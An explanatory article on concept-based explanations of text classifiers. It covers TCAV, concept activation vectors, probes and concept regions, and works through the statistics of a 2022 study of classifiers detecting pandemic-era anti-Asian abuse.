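# Defining concepts to explain text classifiers: annotated examples, topic models and minimal templates

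## What it means to explain a text classifier by concepts

A text classifier assigns labels to pieces of text, such as "spam" to an email or "toxic" to an online comment. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate with long lists of numbers that people cannot read. Researchers have therefore built methods for finding which properties of a text make a label more likely. Many of these methods score single words. A concept-based explanation instead measures how much the classifier relies on an idea that people recognise, such as negative sentiment, whatever words express it. Someone must first define the idea, usually by choosing texts that represent it, and a poor choice gives a misleading measurement.

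### From comment to score

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a toxicity classifier that Hanu released publicly in 2020. It was trained on over 1.8 million public comments from the Civil Comments platform. Human annotators marked the comments for toxicity and for subtypes such as insult, threat and identity attack, and each label's value is the fraction of annotators who chose it.

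This classifier's encoder f, the pretrained language model RoBERTa, turns a comment's text x into a representation r = f(x), a vector of numbers that stands for the whole comment. The final layers h then compute z = h(r), where z is a logit for each label, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. A classifier that scores each label separately usually converts a logit to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes adding layers to a pretrained encoder as a successful approach for models of up to about a billion parameters. It treats the much larger models that people steer with prompts as a separate case that needs different explanation methods, so findings about the RoBERTa classifier do not automatically apply to those models.

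Nejadgholi and colleagues give an example in which the classifier assigns "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raises it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." leaves it at 0.01. By the conversion above, the word "terrible" moves the logit from about −4.6 to about 0.2. The classifier could be responding to negative sentiment or just to the word "terrible", and one example isn't enough to tell which.

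### What word scores leave out

The most common way to explain a single prediction is word attribution, which scores each word in the text by how much it contributed to the result. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores.

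Explaining a classifier's predictions can reveal faults that its accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The most important words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

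*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Applied to a text classifier, SHAP writes the output for one text as a sum, φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the expected output when none of the words are known and each other φ belongs to one word. SHAP computes a word's φ by comparing the output with and without the word for every possible subset of the remaining words and taking a weighted average of the differences. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of values meets three requirements: the values add up to the output, absent words get zero, and a word's value never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. The number of subsets doubles with every word, so in practice people approximate the values.

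Neither sum has a term for negative sentiment. On the comment about terrible people, LIME or SHAP would presumably put most of the weight on "terrible". On another comment the weight might fall on "disgusting", and the reader would have to infer that the classifier responds to something the two words share. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit for images. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of particular image patches cannot explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP cannot give the importance of sentiment in text, because sentiment is not one of the classifier's direct inputs.

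Adding up the scores of all words on a list of negative words would only partly fix this. It would catch "terrible" and "disgusting" but miss "we never feel anything for these characters", an example review sentence in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021). The negative judgement in that sentence comes from the combination of words, and very little of it comes from any word that is negative by itself.

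### One prediction or a whole class

LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which concern the prediction for one text. A moderator who wants to know why the system blocked a particular comment needs this kind. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over many texts, which a developer needs to find out whether the "insult" label depends on sentiment in general. Concept explanations are usually global, though Madsen and colleagues prefer the name "class explanations" because a concept score concerns one label at a time.

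Ribeiro and colleagues propose giving the user a general picture of the classifier by selecting a small set of representative predictions and showing the local explanation of each. They also note that a feature that matters globally may not matter around a given text, and vice versa. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that local explanations of two inputs from the same class can contradict each other. They propose a single number for the whole class, computed from a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in representation space that stands for a concept.

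The explanation shown to a user can be simple. *ConSim* (2025) contains a global explanation of a classifier that predicts occupations from text. It presents each concept as a short list of words and marks the occupations that the concept favours. The concept with "attorneys", "lawyer" and "counsel" has a plus sign for attorney, as expected. Another has "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent", and a plus sign for physician. It is hard to see what idea this second list represents, so its plus sign does not help the user understand why the classifier predicts physician.

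### Three conditions for a concept

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a concept is not easy to define precisely and offer three conditions instead. The examples of a concept must be meaningful on their own, and different people should associate similar meanings with them. The examples must also be coherent, meaning similar to each other and different from the examples of other concepts. Finally, the concept must be important for predicting the class. The "paris" list fails at least the coherence condition.

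Ghorbani and colleagues tested two of the conditions on people, using images. To check coherence, they showed about 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one did not belong. Participants answered correctly in 99% of cases for concepts an algorithm had extracted and in 97% for concepts people had labelled by hand. To check meaning, they asked participants to describe a concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. Participants therefore agreed much more about which images belonged together than about what those images had in common.

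In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, one reviewer called the conditions ill-defined. Cars are surely a meaningful concept, the reviewer wrote, yet they can look very different from one another. The objection is stronger for text. Two sentences can express the same contempt without sharing a word, so coherence has to mean similar meaning rather than similar appearance, and people are less sure when they judge meaning.

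The importance condition causes the most trouble. Ghorbani and colleagues define it strictly, so that a concept is important for a class if its presence is necessary for the correct prediction of that class. Negative sentiment fails this test for toxicity. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "You are so smart for a woman", which is an insult but contains a positive word. Negative sentiment is not sufficient for toxicity either, since their other example, "Muslims are grieving", carries negative sentiment but is not abusive.

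Nejadgholi and colleagues use "negative sentiment" to mean the tone of the words, which they take from a lexicon in which people have rated words for how positive or negative they are. If it meant the speaker's hostility towards people instead, both counterexamples would disappear. The second sentence would be negative because the speaker belittles the listener, and the first would not be, since the speaker may well be sympathetic. But hostility towards people is very nearly what "toxic" means, so learning that a toxicity classifier responds to it would tell a developer almost nothing. Nejadgholi and colleagues also soften the condition, requiring only that a person *expects* a concept to be important for the task. This is more workable because it leaves open whether the classifier uses the concept, and how strongly.

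It also separates what matters for the task from what the model relies on. In the image classifier they studied, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for recognising basketball pictures was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they examined, 48 contained a jersey. Basketball doesn't require jerseys. Concept explanations are useful largely because they can reveal this kind of mismatch.

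### The concept, the learned feature and the probe

A concept in this sense is defined by a person, while the classifier learns a pattern in its representations that may not match it. Nejadgholi and colleagues call this pattern the feature and state that they assume it aligns closely with the concept. This assumption can fail. For example, a classifier might have learned a pattern for swearing that also responds to most strongly negative adjectives. In a test with such adjectives, it would appear sensitive to "negative sentiment", although it has learned only a cruder category.

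An older and seemingly similar technique, the probing classifier or probe, tests whether a model's representations contain information about a property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method: one collects a trained model's representations of many texts, without changing the model, and trains a second classifier to predict the property from them. If a probe could predict a comment's sentiment from the toxicity classifier's representations, they would contain information about sentiment, but this would not show whether the final layers use it.

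In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed how much information a model's representations can contain about a property that does not help with its task. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from the models' representations with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For a recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8%, against 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the models started. Replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy for the simplest model from about 84% to 60%. A RoBERTa classifier also starts from pretrained components, so its representations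 probably contain a great deal that its labels do not depend on.

Intervening on the model gives better evidence. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a property from a language model's representations and tested whether its word predictions changed; high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a newer and larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and a probe for true and false statements. They split the model's internal state into thousands of components and ranked them twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they affect the model's answer. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing these shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing the same number that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe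 flipped about 6%. This is a preprint on one model and one main probe, but it agrees with the earlier work. However, Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which the model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract.

Concept scores of the kind Kim and colleagues introduced start from a direction in the representations, as a probe does. But they also measure whether a label's logit rises when a representation moves in that direction, so they depend on the classifier's final layers too.

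### Why stripes are easier than sentiment

Researchers developed concept explanations on images, where concepts are easy to supply. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, one collects photographs of striped things. Kim and colleagues used about 30 pictures from a search engine in some experiments. A visual concept can also often be cut out of the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted patches showing a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background, and for 20 of the 100 classes the classifier still recognised more than 80% of these collages.

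Sentiment is hard to isolate in text, because a sentence with negative sentiment also has a topic, a target and a register, and mentions particular people. If the examples of negative sentiment include "Muslims are grieving", the resulting concept will also partly represent religion, and a high score might reflect the classifier's reaction to the word "Muslims". Images have this problem too. Photographs of men and women also show age and race, and when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked first. Still, it is easier to find a photograph that shows mostly stripes, such as one of a striped cushion, than a natural sentence that expresses mostly sentiment.

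Researchers have tried several ways around this. People can read real texts and mark the ones that express the concept. An algorithm can search for groups of words or passages that belong together, and then a person can name the groups, or a language model can, as in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). Researchers can also put words from a rated list into a minimal template such as "They are [word]", which adds as little other meaning as possible. Finally, a language model can write the examples or label existing texts.

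Nejadgholi and colleagues justified the templates they proposed by arguing that earlier concept-based work on text either needed "annotated data" or was "limited to the topics extracted by the topic modeling procedure". They cite one study for each limitation, so their claim describes a very small literature. Their templates need no labelled sentences but still depend on annotated words, because the word list behind them contains human ratings for 20,000 English words and the researchers picked by hand the adjectives that can describe people.

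## How example sentences become a score

Much the same calculation can turn concept examples into a score whether they come from annotators, a topic model, a template or a language model. Kim and colleagues called their version Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It needs a trained classifier, texts that express the concept, texts that do not, and a separate set of input texts on which to test the classifier. The method does not change the classifier, and the examples need not come from its training data.

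### Finding a direction

A researcher first runs every concept example through the encoder f and keeps its representation r. Kim and colleagues do the same with random examples and then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Training finds a vector w and a number b such that, as far as possible,

w · r + b > 0 for concept examples, and w · r + b < 0 for random examples.

The dot product w · r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The points where w · r + b equals 0 form a flat boundary between the groups. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the concept side. Scaling w to length 1 gives the CAV v.

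The groups rarely separate perfectly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) say in *Explaining Explainability* that these linear classifiers are usually 80–95% accurate. Low accuracy on examples kept out of training shows that the boundary has not captured the concept. High accuracy is weaker evidence that it has, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If the concept examples are tweets and the random texts are Wikipedia comments, the boundary may only separate tweets from comments.

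Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, used a simpler CAV for RoBERTa classifiers that detect abusive language. They took the plain average of N concept representations:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

They chose this formula because it uses no random texts. They had tried the linear version first, but the choice of random texts affected the results so strongly that they were not reproducible. A year later, in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) returned to the linear version, training each CAV on a different sample of concept examples and random texts.

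The instability is expected. Even the smaller version of RoBERTa represents a text with 768 numbers. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of texts, even random ones, and many different boundaries can separate the same two groups. The boundary that training finds therefore depends a good deal on the particular random texts.

### Counting the texts whose logit rises

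The next step tests whether the classifier's final layers respond to the direction. Let hₖ(r) be the logit for label k. For an input text x with representation r = f(x), the directional derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when r moves a very small distance ε along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(r + εv) − hₖ(r)] / ε = ∇hₖ(r) · v.

The gradient ∇hₖ(r) lists how fast the logit changes as each number in r increases. Suppose representations had only two numbers and the CAV were (0.6, 0.8). For a text with the gradient (2, −1), the derivative along the CAV would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in that direction would raise the logit. If the gradient were (1, −1), the derivative would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the same step would lower the logit.

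The TCAV score is the share of input texts X with a positive derivative:

TCAV = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|.

If the logit rises for 1,400 of 2,000 texts, the score is 0.7. Kim and colleagues use inputs that carry the label under study, which for "toxic" would be toxic comments. In the 2022 abuse paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues instead used 2,000 random tweets and observed that the choice of inputs made little difference for their two-class classifiers.

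The score depends only on the sign of the derivative. A concept that raises every logit slightly scores 1, while a concept that raises 60% of the logits steeply and lowers the rest slightly scores 0.6. Because the score measures how consistent a concept's influence is, the 2023 paper added a second score for the size of that influence.

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them, and varied how reliable the captions were for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would lose accuracy. For cabs and cucumbers, the scores for the picture and caption concepts closely followed these results. This is good evidence that the derivative can track what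 a network uses, although a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than sentiment is from the rest of a sentence.

### Random concepts

Because a linear classifier produces a CAV from any examples, even meaningless ones, a single high score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and a new batch of random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than the spread of the scores would explain. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

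For the linear version, 0.5 is neutral because of a symmetry. To make a random concept, one trains the linear classifier on two batches of random texts, A and B, treating A as the concept. Swapping A and B reverses the CAV and the sign of every derivative, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Over many pairs, the scores should average about 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues found that the mean for random CAVs was often very close to this. They still compare concept scores with the random scores rather than with 0.5, which is safer because the symmetry fails if the texts in A and B come from different sources.

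The neutral value is different for averaged CAVs. In the 2022 abuse paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues collected 100 examples for each concept and computed 1,000 CAVs, each the average of five randomly chosen examples. Their random concept, made of unrelated tweets, had a mean score of 0.00 for all five classifiers. They concluded that the classifiers did not associate unrelated tweets with abuse. But by the formula, a score of 0 means the logit did not rise for any of the 2,000 input tweets, and Kim and colleagues would read that as a consistent negative influence, which is odd for random tweets.

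### The shared offset in an average

A possible explanation, which is an inference from the formulas and which Nejadgholi and colleagues did not test, is that all texts have part of their representation in common. An averaged CAV then has the form v = m + c, where m is the shared offset and c is what distinguishes the concept from other texts. The derivative splits in the same way:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(r) · m + ∇hₖ(r) · c.

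Suppose the offset contributes −2 to the derivative for every input text (the numbers here are invented). If the concept part contributes +1, the derivative is −1 and the concept scores 0, even though it raises the logit compared with ordinary text. If the concept part contributes +3, the derivative is +1 and the concept scores 1. Subtracting the offset from the CAV would raise the first score to 1 and leave the second unchanged.

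| Contribution of the concept part | Derivative with the plain average | Score | Derivative without the offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| near 0 (random concept) | about −2 | 0 | near 0, either sign | about 0.5 over many CAVs |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| +3 | +1 | 1 | +3 | 1 |

If this is right, a score of 0 from an averaged CAV could mean that the concept lowers the logit, has no effect, or raises it by less than the offset lowers it. The linear version largely avoids this problem because both groups contain the offset, so the offset does not help separate them. The stability of averages would also be weaker evidence that their concept parts are stable. Every average contains the whole offset, so averages from different samples would resemble each other even if their concept parts varied a lot.

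An easy way to check whether an offset causes the zeros is to subtract the mean representation of a large set of random texts from each averaged CAV and compute the scores again. If it does, the random concept should move to about 0.5. The subtraction gives a known kind of CAV, the difference of means. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found it about 46 times faster to compute, on average, than the usual version. It would have suited the 2022 study because its formula needs no decision boundary, and it cancels a shared offset.

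The spread of the published scores is consistent with this. For the concept "generic hate" and a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, the 1,000 CAVs, each averaged from five tweets, had a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The highest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.43, which occurs when every CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, so most CAVs must have scored close to 0 or 1. About three quarters of them raised the logit for nearly all tweets, and most of the others raised it for hardly any. The mean therefore does not describe a typical CAV.

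Nicolson and colleagues describe the extreme case of this behaviour. If the layers after the representation are all linear, the gradient is the same for every input, so all derivatives have the same sign and a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. They therefore avoid such layers. RoBERTa classifiers usually have one non-linear layer after the representation, which allows scores in between but may leave most gradients pointing in roughly the same direction.

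### What the t-test leaves out

A t-test assumes independent observations. The 1,000 scores for a concept in the 2022 study are not independent, because they all come from the same 100 tweets and each tweet enters about 50 of the averages. There are over 75 million ways to choose five tweets from 100, so a researcher could compute millions of CAVs and keep lowering the p-value without adding any new tweets.

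The effect on the result can be large. For tweets with implicit anti-Asian abuse from one dataset, the Wikipedia classifier had a mean score of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.44, against a mean of 0.00 for the random concept. Ignoring the tiny spread of the random scores, the t-statistic is

t = 0.32 / (0.44 / √n).

With n = 1,000, t is about 23, far beyond the paper's threshold of p < 0.001. But 100 tweets can form only 20 groups of five without reusing a tweet. With n = 20, the same mean and spread give t ≈ 3.3 and p ≈ 0.004, which misses the threshold. The paper does not mark this score as significant, so its significance marks do not match the results of the standard formula with 1,000 observations per concept.

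Even with the smaller n, the test covers only sampling from the tweets that the researchers had collected. It doesn't show whether another person's examples of implicit abuse would give a similar score, which is what a reader wants to know. The linear procedure has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues change the random examples from run to run but keep the concept examples fixed, and Nicolson and colleagues, who train 30 CAVs per concept, do the same. A very small p-value then shows that the choice of random texts is unlikely to explain the result, but it doesn't account for the choice of concept examples, which in text is probably the larger source of error. To measure that error, several people would have to collect examples of the same concept separately, and n would be the number of collections.

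### How many random texts are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a CAV varies when the concept examples stay fixed and the number N of random texts grows. They added up the variances of the CAV's entries and proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this total shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random texts should therefore cut the total variance to a tenth. One of the conditions is that the CAV settles on a fixed direction as N grows.

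They tested the prediction on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. For text, they used film reviews and two models. One was a BERT sentiment classifier, whose concepts were sets of hand-picked adjectives, and the other was SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small generative language model. They varied N from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each size. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for every model and every method of computing the CAV that they tried. This suggests that the irreproducible results of 2022 came at least partly from using too few random texts, though nobody appears to have rerun that study with more.

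A steadier CAV does not always give a steadier TCAV score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the score stayed about the same as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivative is close to zero. Suppose a fifth of the input texts have a true derivative of exactly 0. Any remaining error in the CAV, however small, pushes each of these derivatives above or below zero, and since the error is the same for all texts, many of them may switch together. The score could then keep swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 however large N gets. Where the final layers are nearly linear, almost all inputs could be borderline, and the score could jump between 0 and 1.

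Wenkmann and Garreau's remedy is to average scores across many CAVs. With 2,000 random texts, for example, it is better to train many CAVs on separate portions than to train one CAV on all of them, because the variance of the mean score is inversely proportional to the number of CAVs. This supports the repeated runs that Kim and colleagues recommended. For uses that need the direction itself, such as steering a model's output, it is better to train one CAV on as many random texts as possible. The exact numbers depend on the model and the layer, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise users to recalculate them for each new classifier.

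### Layers, opposites and entangled concepts

Using more random texts does not help if the CAV represents the wrong thing. Nicolson and colleagues investigated this with pictures of coloured, textured shapes, which they generated so that they knew which properties defined each class. They found that a concept's measured influence on a class can depend on which layer the representations come from. In one network, linear classifiers recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer they used, yet the measured influence of "cross" on the class "solid red squares" was positive in one layer and negative in the next.

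To see how common this is, they computed a consistency score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for a standard photograph classifier. Still, 23% of the concept and class pairs for the generated pictures and 14% for the photograph classifier scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They recommend testing several layers. The two abuse papers take their CAVs only from the encoder's final output, so their scores describe the classifier's response only at that point.

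Concepts that occur together in the training data can also end up in one CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which only triangles were red. The concept "red" then received a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the definition of the class. Because the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, they concluded that it probably did not use the colour and that the high score was misleading. But since every red shape was a triangle, a network could have raised its logit for red and still made no mistakes. The score therefore cannot show whether the network used the colour. The same problem arises with a toxicity classifier if its training comments mention a religious group mostly in hostile contexts, because a CAV for the group may then also partly represent hostility.

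The texts used to represent a concept's absence also matter. In a test on pictures of skin lesions, CAVs for medical concepts distinguished concept pictures from random ones with only 50–65% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues therefore replaced the random pictures with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for example, was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, presumably because both had been trained against the same pictures. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

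Kim and colleagues suggested choosing the contrasting examples deliberately, for instance by training "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" to find what is specific to stripes. For sentiment, one could train negative sentences against positive ones on the same subjects. This would remove much of the influence of subject matter, but the score would then measure whether negative sentiment matters compared with praise rather than with ordinary text.

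### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

All these versions assume that moving in a single direction adds more of the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that there is no reason to expect a classifier to arrange its representations this way, because nobody trained it on the concept. Their example is a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Just before the output, the network has to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them, such as at the corners of a square. But if tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners, no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, so no CAV can represent stripes even though the network keeps the two groups apart. Negative sentiment could be spread out in the same way, with insults in one part of the space and expressions of grief in another.

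The new score, TCAR, represents a concept as a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. A function κ(r, r′) measures how close two representations are. The concept density at a point r is the average of κ between r and the concept examples, minus the average of κ between r and the examples without the concept. It is positive where concept examples are more tightly packed than the others. Because computing this density is slow for large sets, a support vector classifier, which can learn curved boundaries, determines the region in practice. TCAR is the share of a class's inputs whose representations fall inside the region.

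Crabbé and van der Schaar report that regions describe the location of concepts more accurately than CAVs do, and that TCAR scores agree better with human annotations of which concepts occur in a class. But TCAR drops the derivative that made TCAV more than a probe. Its formula never uses the final layers, so two classifiers with the same encoder and opposite final layers would get the same TCAR scores for a given set of labelled texts. A TCAR score can therefore be high for a concept that the classifier ignores, just as a probe's accuracy can. One would expect TCAR scores to agree better with human annotations, because they measure how often a concept occurs in a class.

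The derivative is therefore worth keeping for studying what a classifier relies on, and the objection is a reason to test each CAV first. If a linear classifier does poorly on new examples of the concept while one with a curved boundary does well, the concept probably does not lie in one direction, and its TCAV score should not be trusted. Splitting the concept into narrower ones, such as insult and grief, may then give usable directions. A plain average does not allow this test, because it produces a vector for any set of texts and involves no classifier whose accuracy could be checked.

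## Concepts defined by annotated examples

The most direct way to define a concept is to collect real texts that express it. A researcher can pick them by hand or draw them from a dataset that annotators have already labeled for the concept. Either way, a person reads whole texts and judges what they mean, so the concept can include meaning that no single word conveys.

### Two small demonstrations

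Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, has a tutorial that tests the concept "positive adjectives" on a small network that classifies IMDB film reviews. The concept examples are phrases such as "so good" and "even greater", padded with full stops and filler to seven tokens, the length the network requires. The tutorial calls the examples "semi-hand curated", but they are roughly chosen and include "grotesque", "antic" and "love it", which contains no adjective. The tutorial compares these examples with five sets of random lines from poems. The concept scored high on three positive test sentences and fairly low on three negative ones, but a TCAV score from three sentences can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

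Crabbé and van der Schaar ran what they call a toy experiment on a similar network. They collected 90 sentences containing positive adjectives and 90 sentences from poems, and checked that the poem sentences contained none. A classifier with a curved boundary then sorted 60 new sentences with 87% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the network's representations encode the concept.

In both demonstrations, a classifier could separate the groups without using sentiment, because lines of verse differ from ordinary sentences in vocabulary and word order, and differ even more from two words surrounded by full stops. Ordinary sentences with neutral adjectives would have been a better contrast.

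### Abuse that appeared with the pandemic

COVID-19 brought a wave of anti-Asian abuse with new words such as "chinavirus". In their 2022 abuse paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues used annotated examples to find out whether classifiers trained on older data would recognise it.

They used four datasets, each reduced to two classes. Two were general and predated the pandemic: Wiki, with about 44,000 Wikipedia comments for training, and Founta, with about 62,000 tweets. The other two contained tweets about the pandemic. EA comes from *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Hale and colleagues, 2020), and its abusive class is hostility against an East Asian target. CH is smaller, with 2,319 tweets, and its abusive class also includes hate against other groups.

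Nejadgholi and colleagues then divided the abusive tweets by hand into explicit and implicit. A tweet counted as explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic, and as implicit otherwise. In CH, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% of those they checked in EA.

The older classifiers did much better on CH than on EA. The Wiki classifier's AUC was 0.74 on CH, meaning that it gave a random abusive tweet a higher score than a random harmless one 74% of the time. Its AUC on EA was 0.64, and guessing would give 0.5. Recall, the share of abusive tweets that a classifier flags, differed even more, at 78% on CH and 21% on EA. The general classifiers missed tweets such as "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

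Vocabulary probably explains part of this. Nejadgholi and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive class. Wiki and CH had 33 words in common, about a quarter of them profane or hateful. Wiki and EA shared only 15, all of them ordinary words such as "people" and "want".

### Six concepts and five classifiers

To measure what the classifiers responded to, they defined six concepts with 100 tweets each. One consisted of random tweets and another of non-hateful tweets that mention COVID-19. The explicit anti-Asian concept contained 14 tweets from EA and 86 from CH. Two concepts covered implicit anti-Asian abuse, one from each dataset, and the last covered generic hate from Founta. They scored each concept with averaged CAVs, using random tweets as inputs.

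The COVID-19 concept scored 0.00 for every classifier, just as the random concept did. The table gives the mean TCAV scores for the other four concepts, followed by each classifier's recall. A dash means the classifier had seen the tweets in training.

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit (EA) | Implicit (CH) | Generic hate | Recall on CH | Recall on EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
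| Wiki, explicit abuse only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| CH | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 | – | 0.66 |
| EA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the general classifiers are sensitive only to explicit anti-Asian abuse, which would explain why they miss most of the abuse in EA. The classifier trained on EA responds to both kinds. The researchers also note that a score of 0 can mean that the concept examples have too little in common. That is less likely here because the EA classifier scored 0.87, so a classifier can learn something these tweets share.

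The classifier trained on CH does not fit this account well. Its score of 0.35 for implicit abuse is counted as no sensitivity, yet the classifier found 66% of the abuse in EA, about three times as much as the Wiki classifier.

### What the scores add to the classifier's own predictions

The formulas suggest a simpler reading of the table. Suppose that the final layers were linear, so that a text's abuse logit is z = w · r + b and the gradient is always w. For a CAV averaged from five tweets with logits z₁ to z₅, the derivative is

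S = w · v = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)/5 − b.

If b is small, S is positive roughly when the classifier rates the five tweets as abusive on average. The TCAV score would then mostly reflect the classifier's predictions for the concept examples.

This is an inference from a simplified model, but it explains most of the results. Random tweets and harmless tweets about COVID-19 score 0 because no classifier rates them as abusive. Generic hate scores 0 for the EA classifier, which learned to flag only hostility against East Asians. If we subtracted the average representation of random tweets, as suggested earlier for averaged CAVs, the score would instead measure whether the classifier rates the examples as more abusive than ordinary tweets.

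If this reading is right, a developer could learn nearly as much by running the classifier on the 100 implicit tweets and counting how many it flags. This would estimate recall with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and a moderator would understand the estimate more easily than a TCAV score. Nejadgholi and colleagues turned to TCAV because separate test sets for explicit and implicit abuse are too costly, but the 100 labelled tweets are already a small test set for recall.

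### Choosing texts for retraining

The same study also used the explicit concept to decide which new texts to add to a classifier's training data. Nejadgholi and colleagues reasoned that a classifier that already recognises explicit abuse would learn most from implicit abuse. They therefore defined a score for a single text, the Degree of Explicitness (DoE). To compute it, one averages the representation of the new text with those of two explicitly abusive tweets:

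v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new)/3.

One then computes the TCAV score for v, repeats this with many other pairs of explicit tweets, and takes the mean. The mean should stay close to 1 if the new text is also explicit, but an implicit text should pull v away from explicit abuse and lower it. On abusive tweets from EA and CH, DoE separated explicit from implicit abuse, whereas the classifier's confidence had a similar distribution for both.

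They then retrained the Wiki classifier after adding the EA training tweets with the lowest DoE. For comparison, they instead added the tweets the classifier was least confident about, a common way to choose new training data. They tried adding between 1,000 and 6,000 tweets and reported each method's best result. F1 in the table combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are abusive.

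| Tweets added to Wiki | AUC on EA | F1 on EA | F1 on Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest DoE | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

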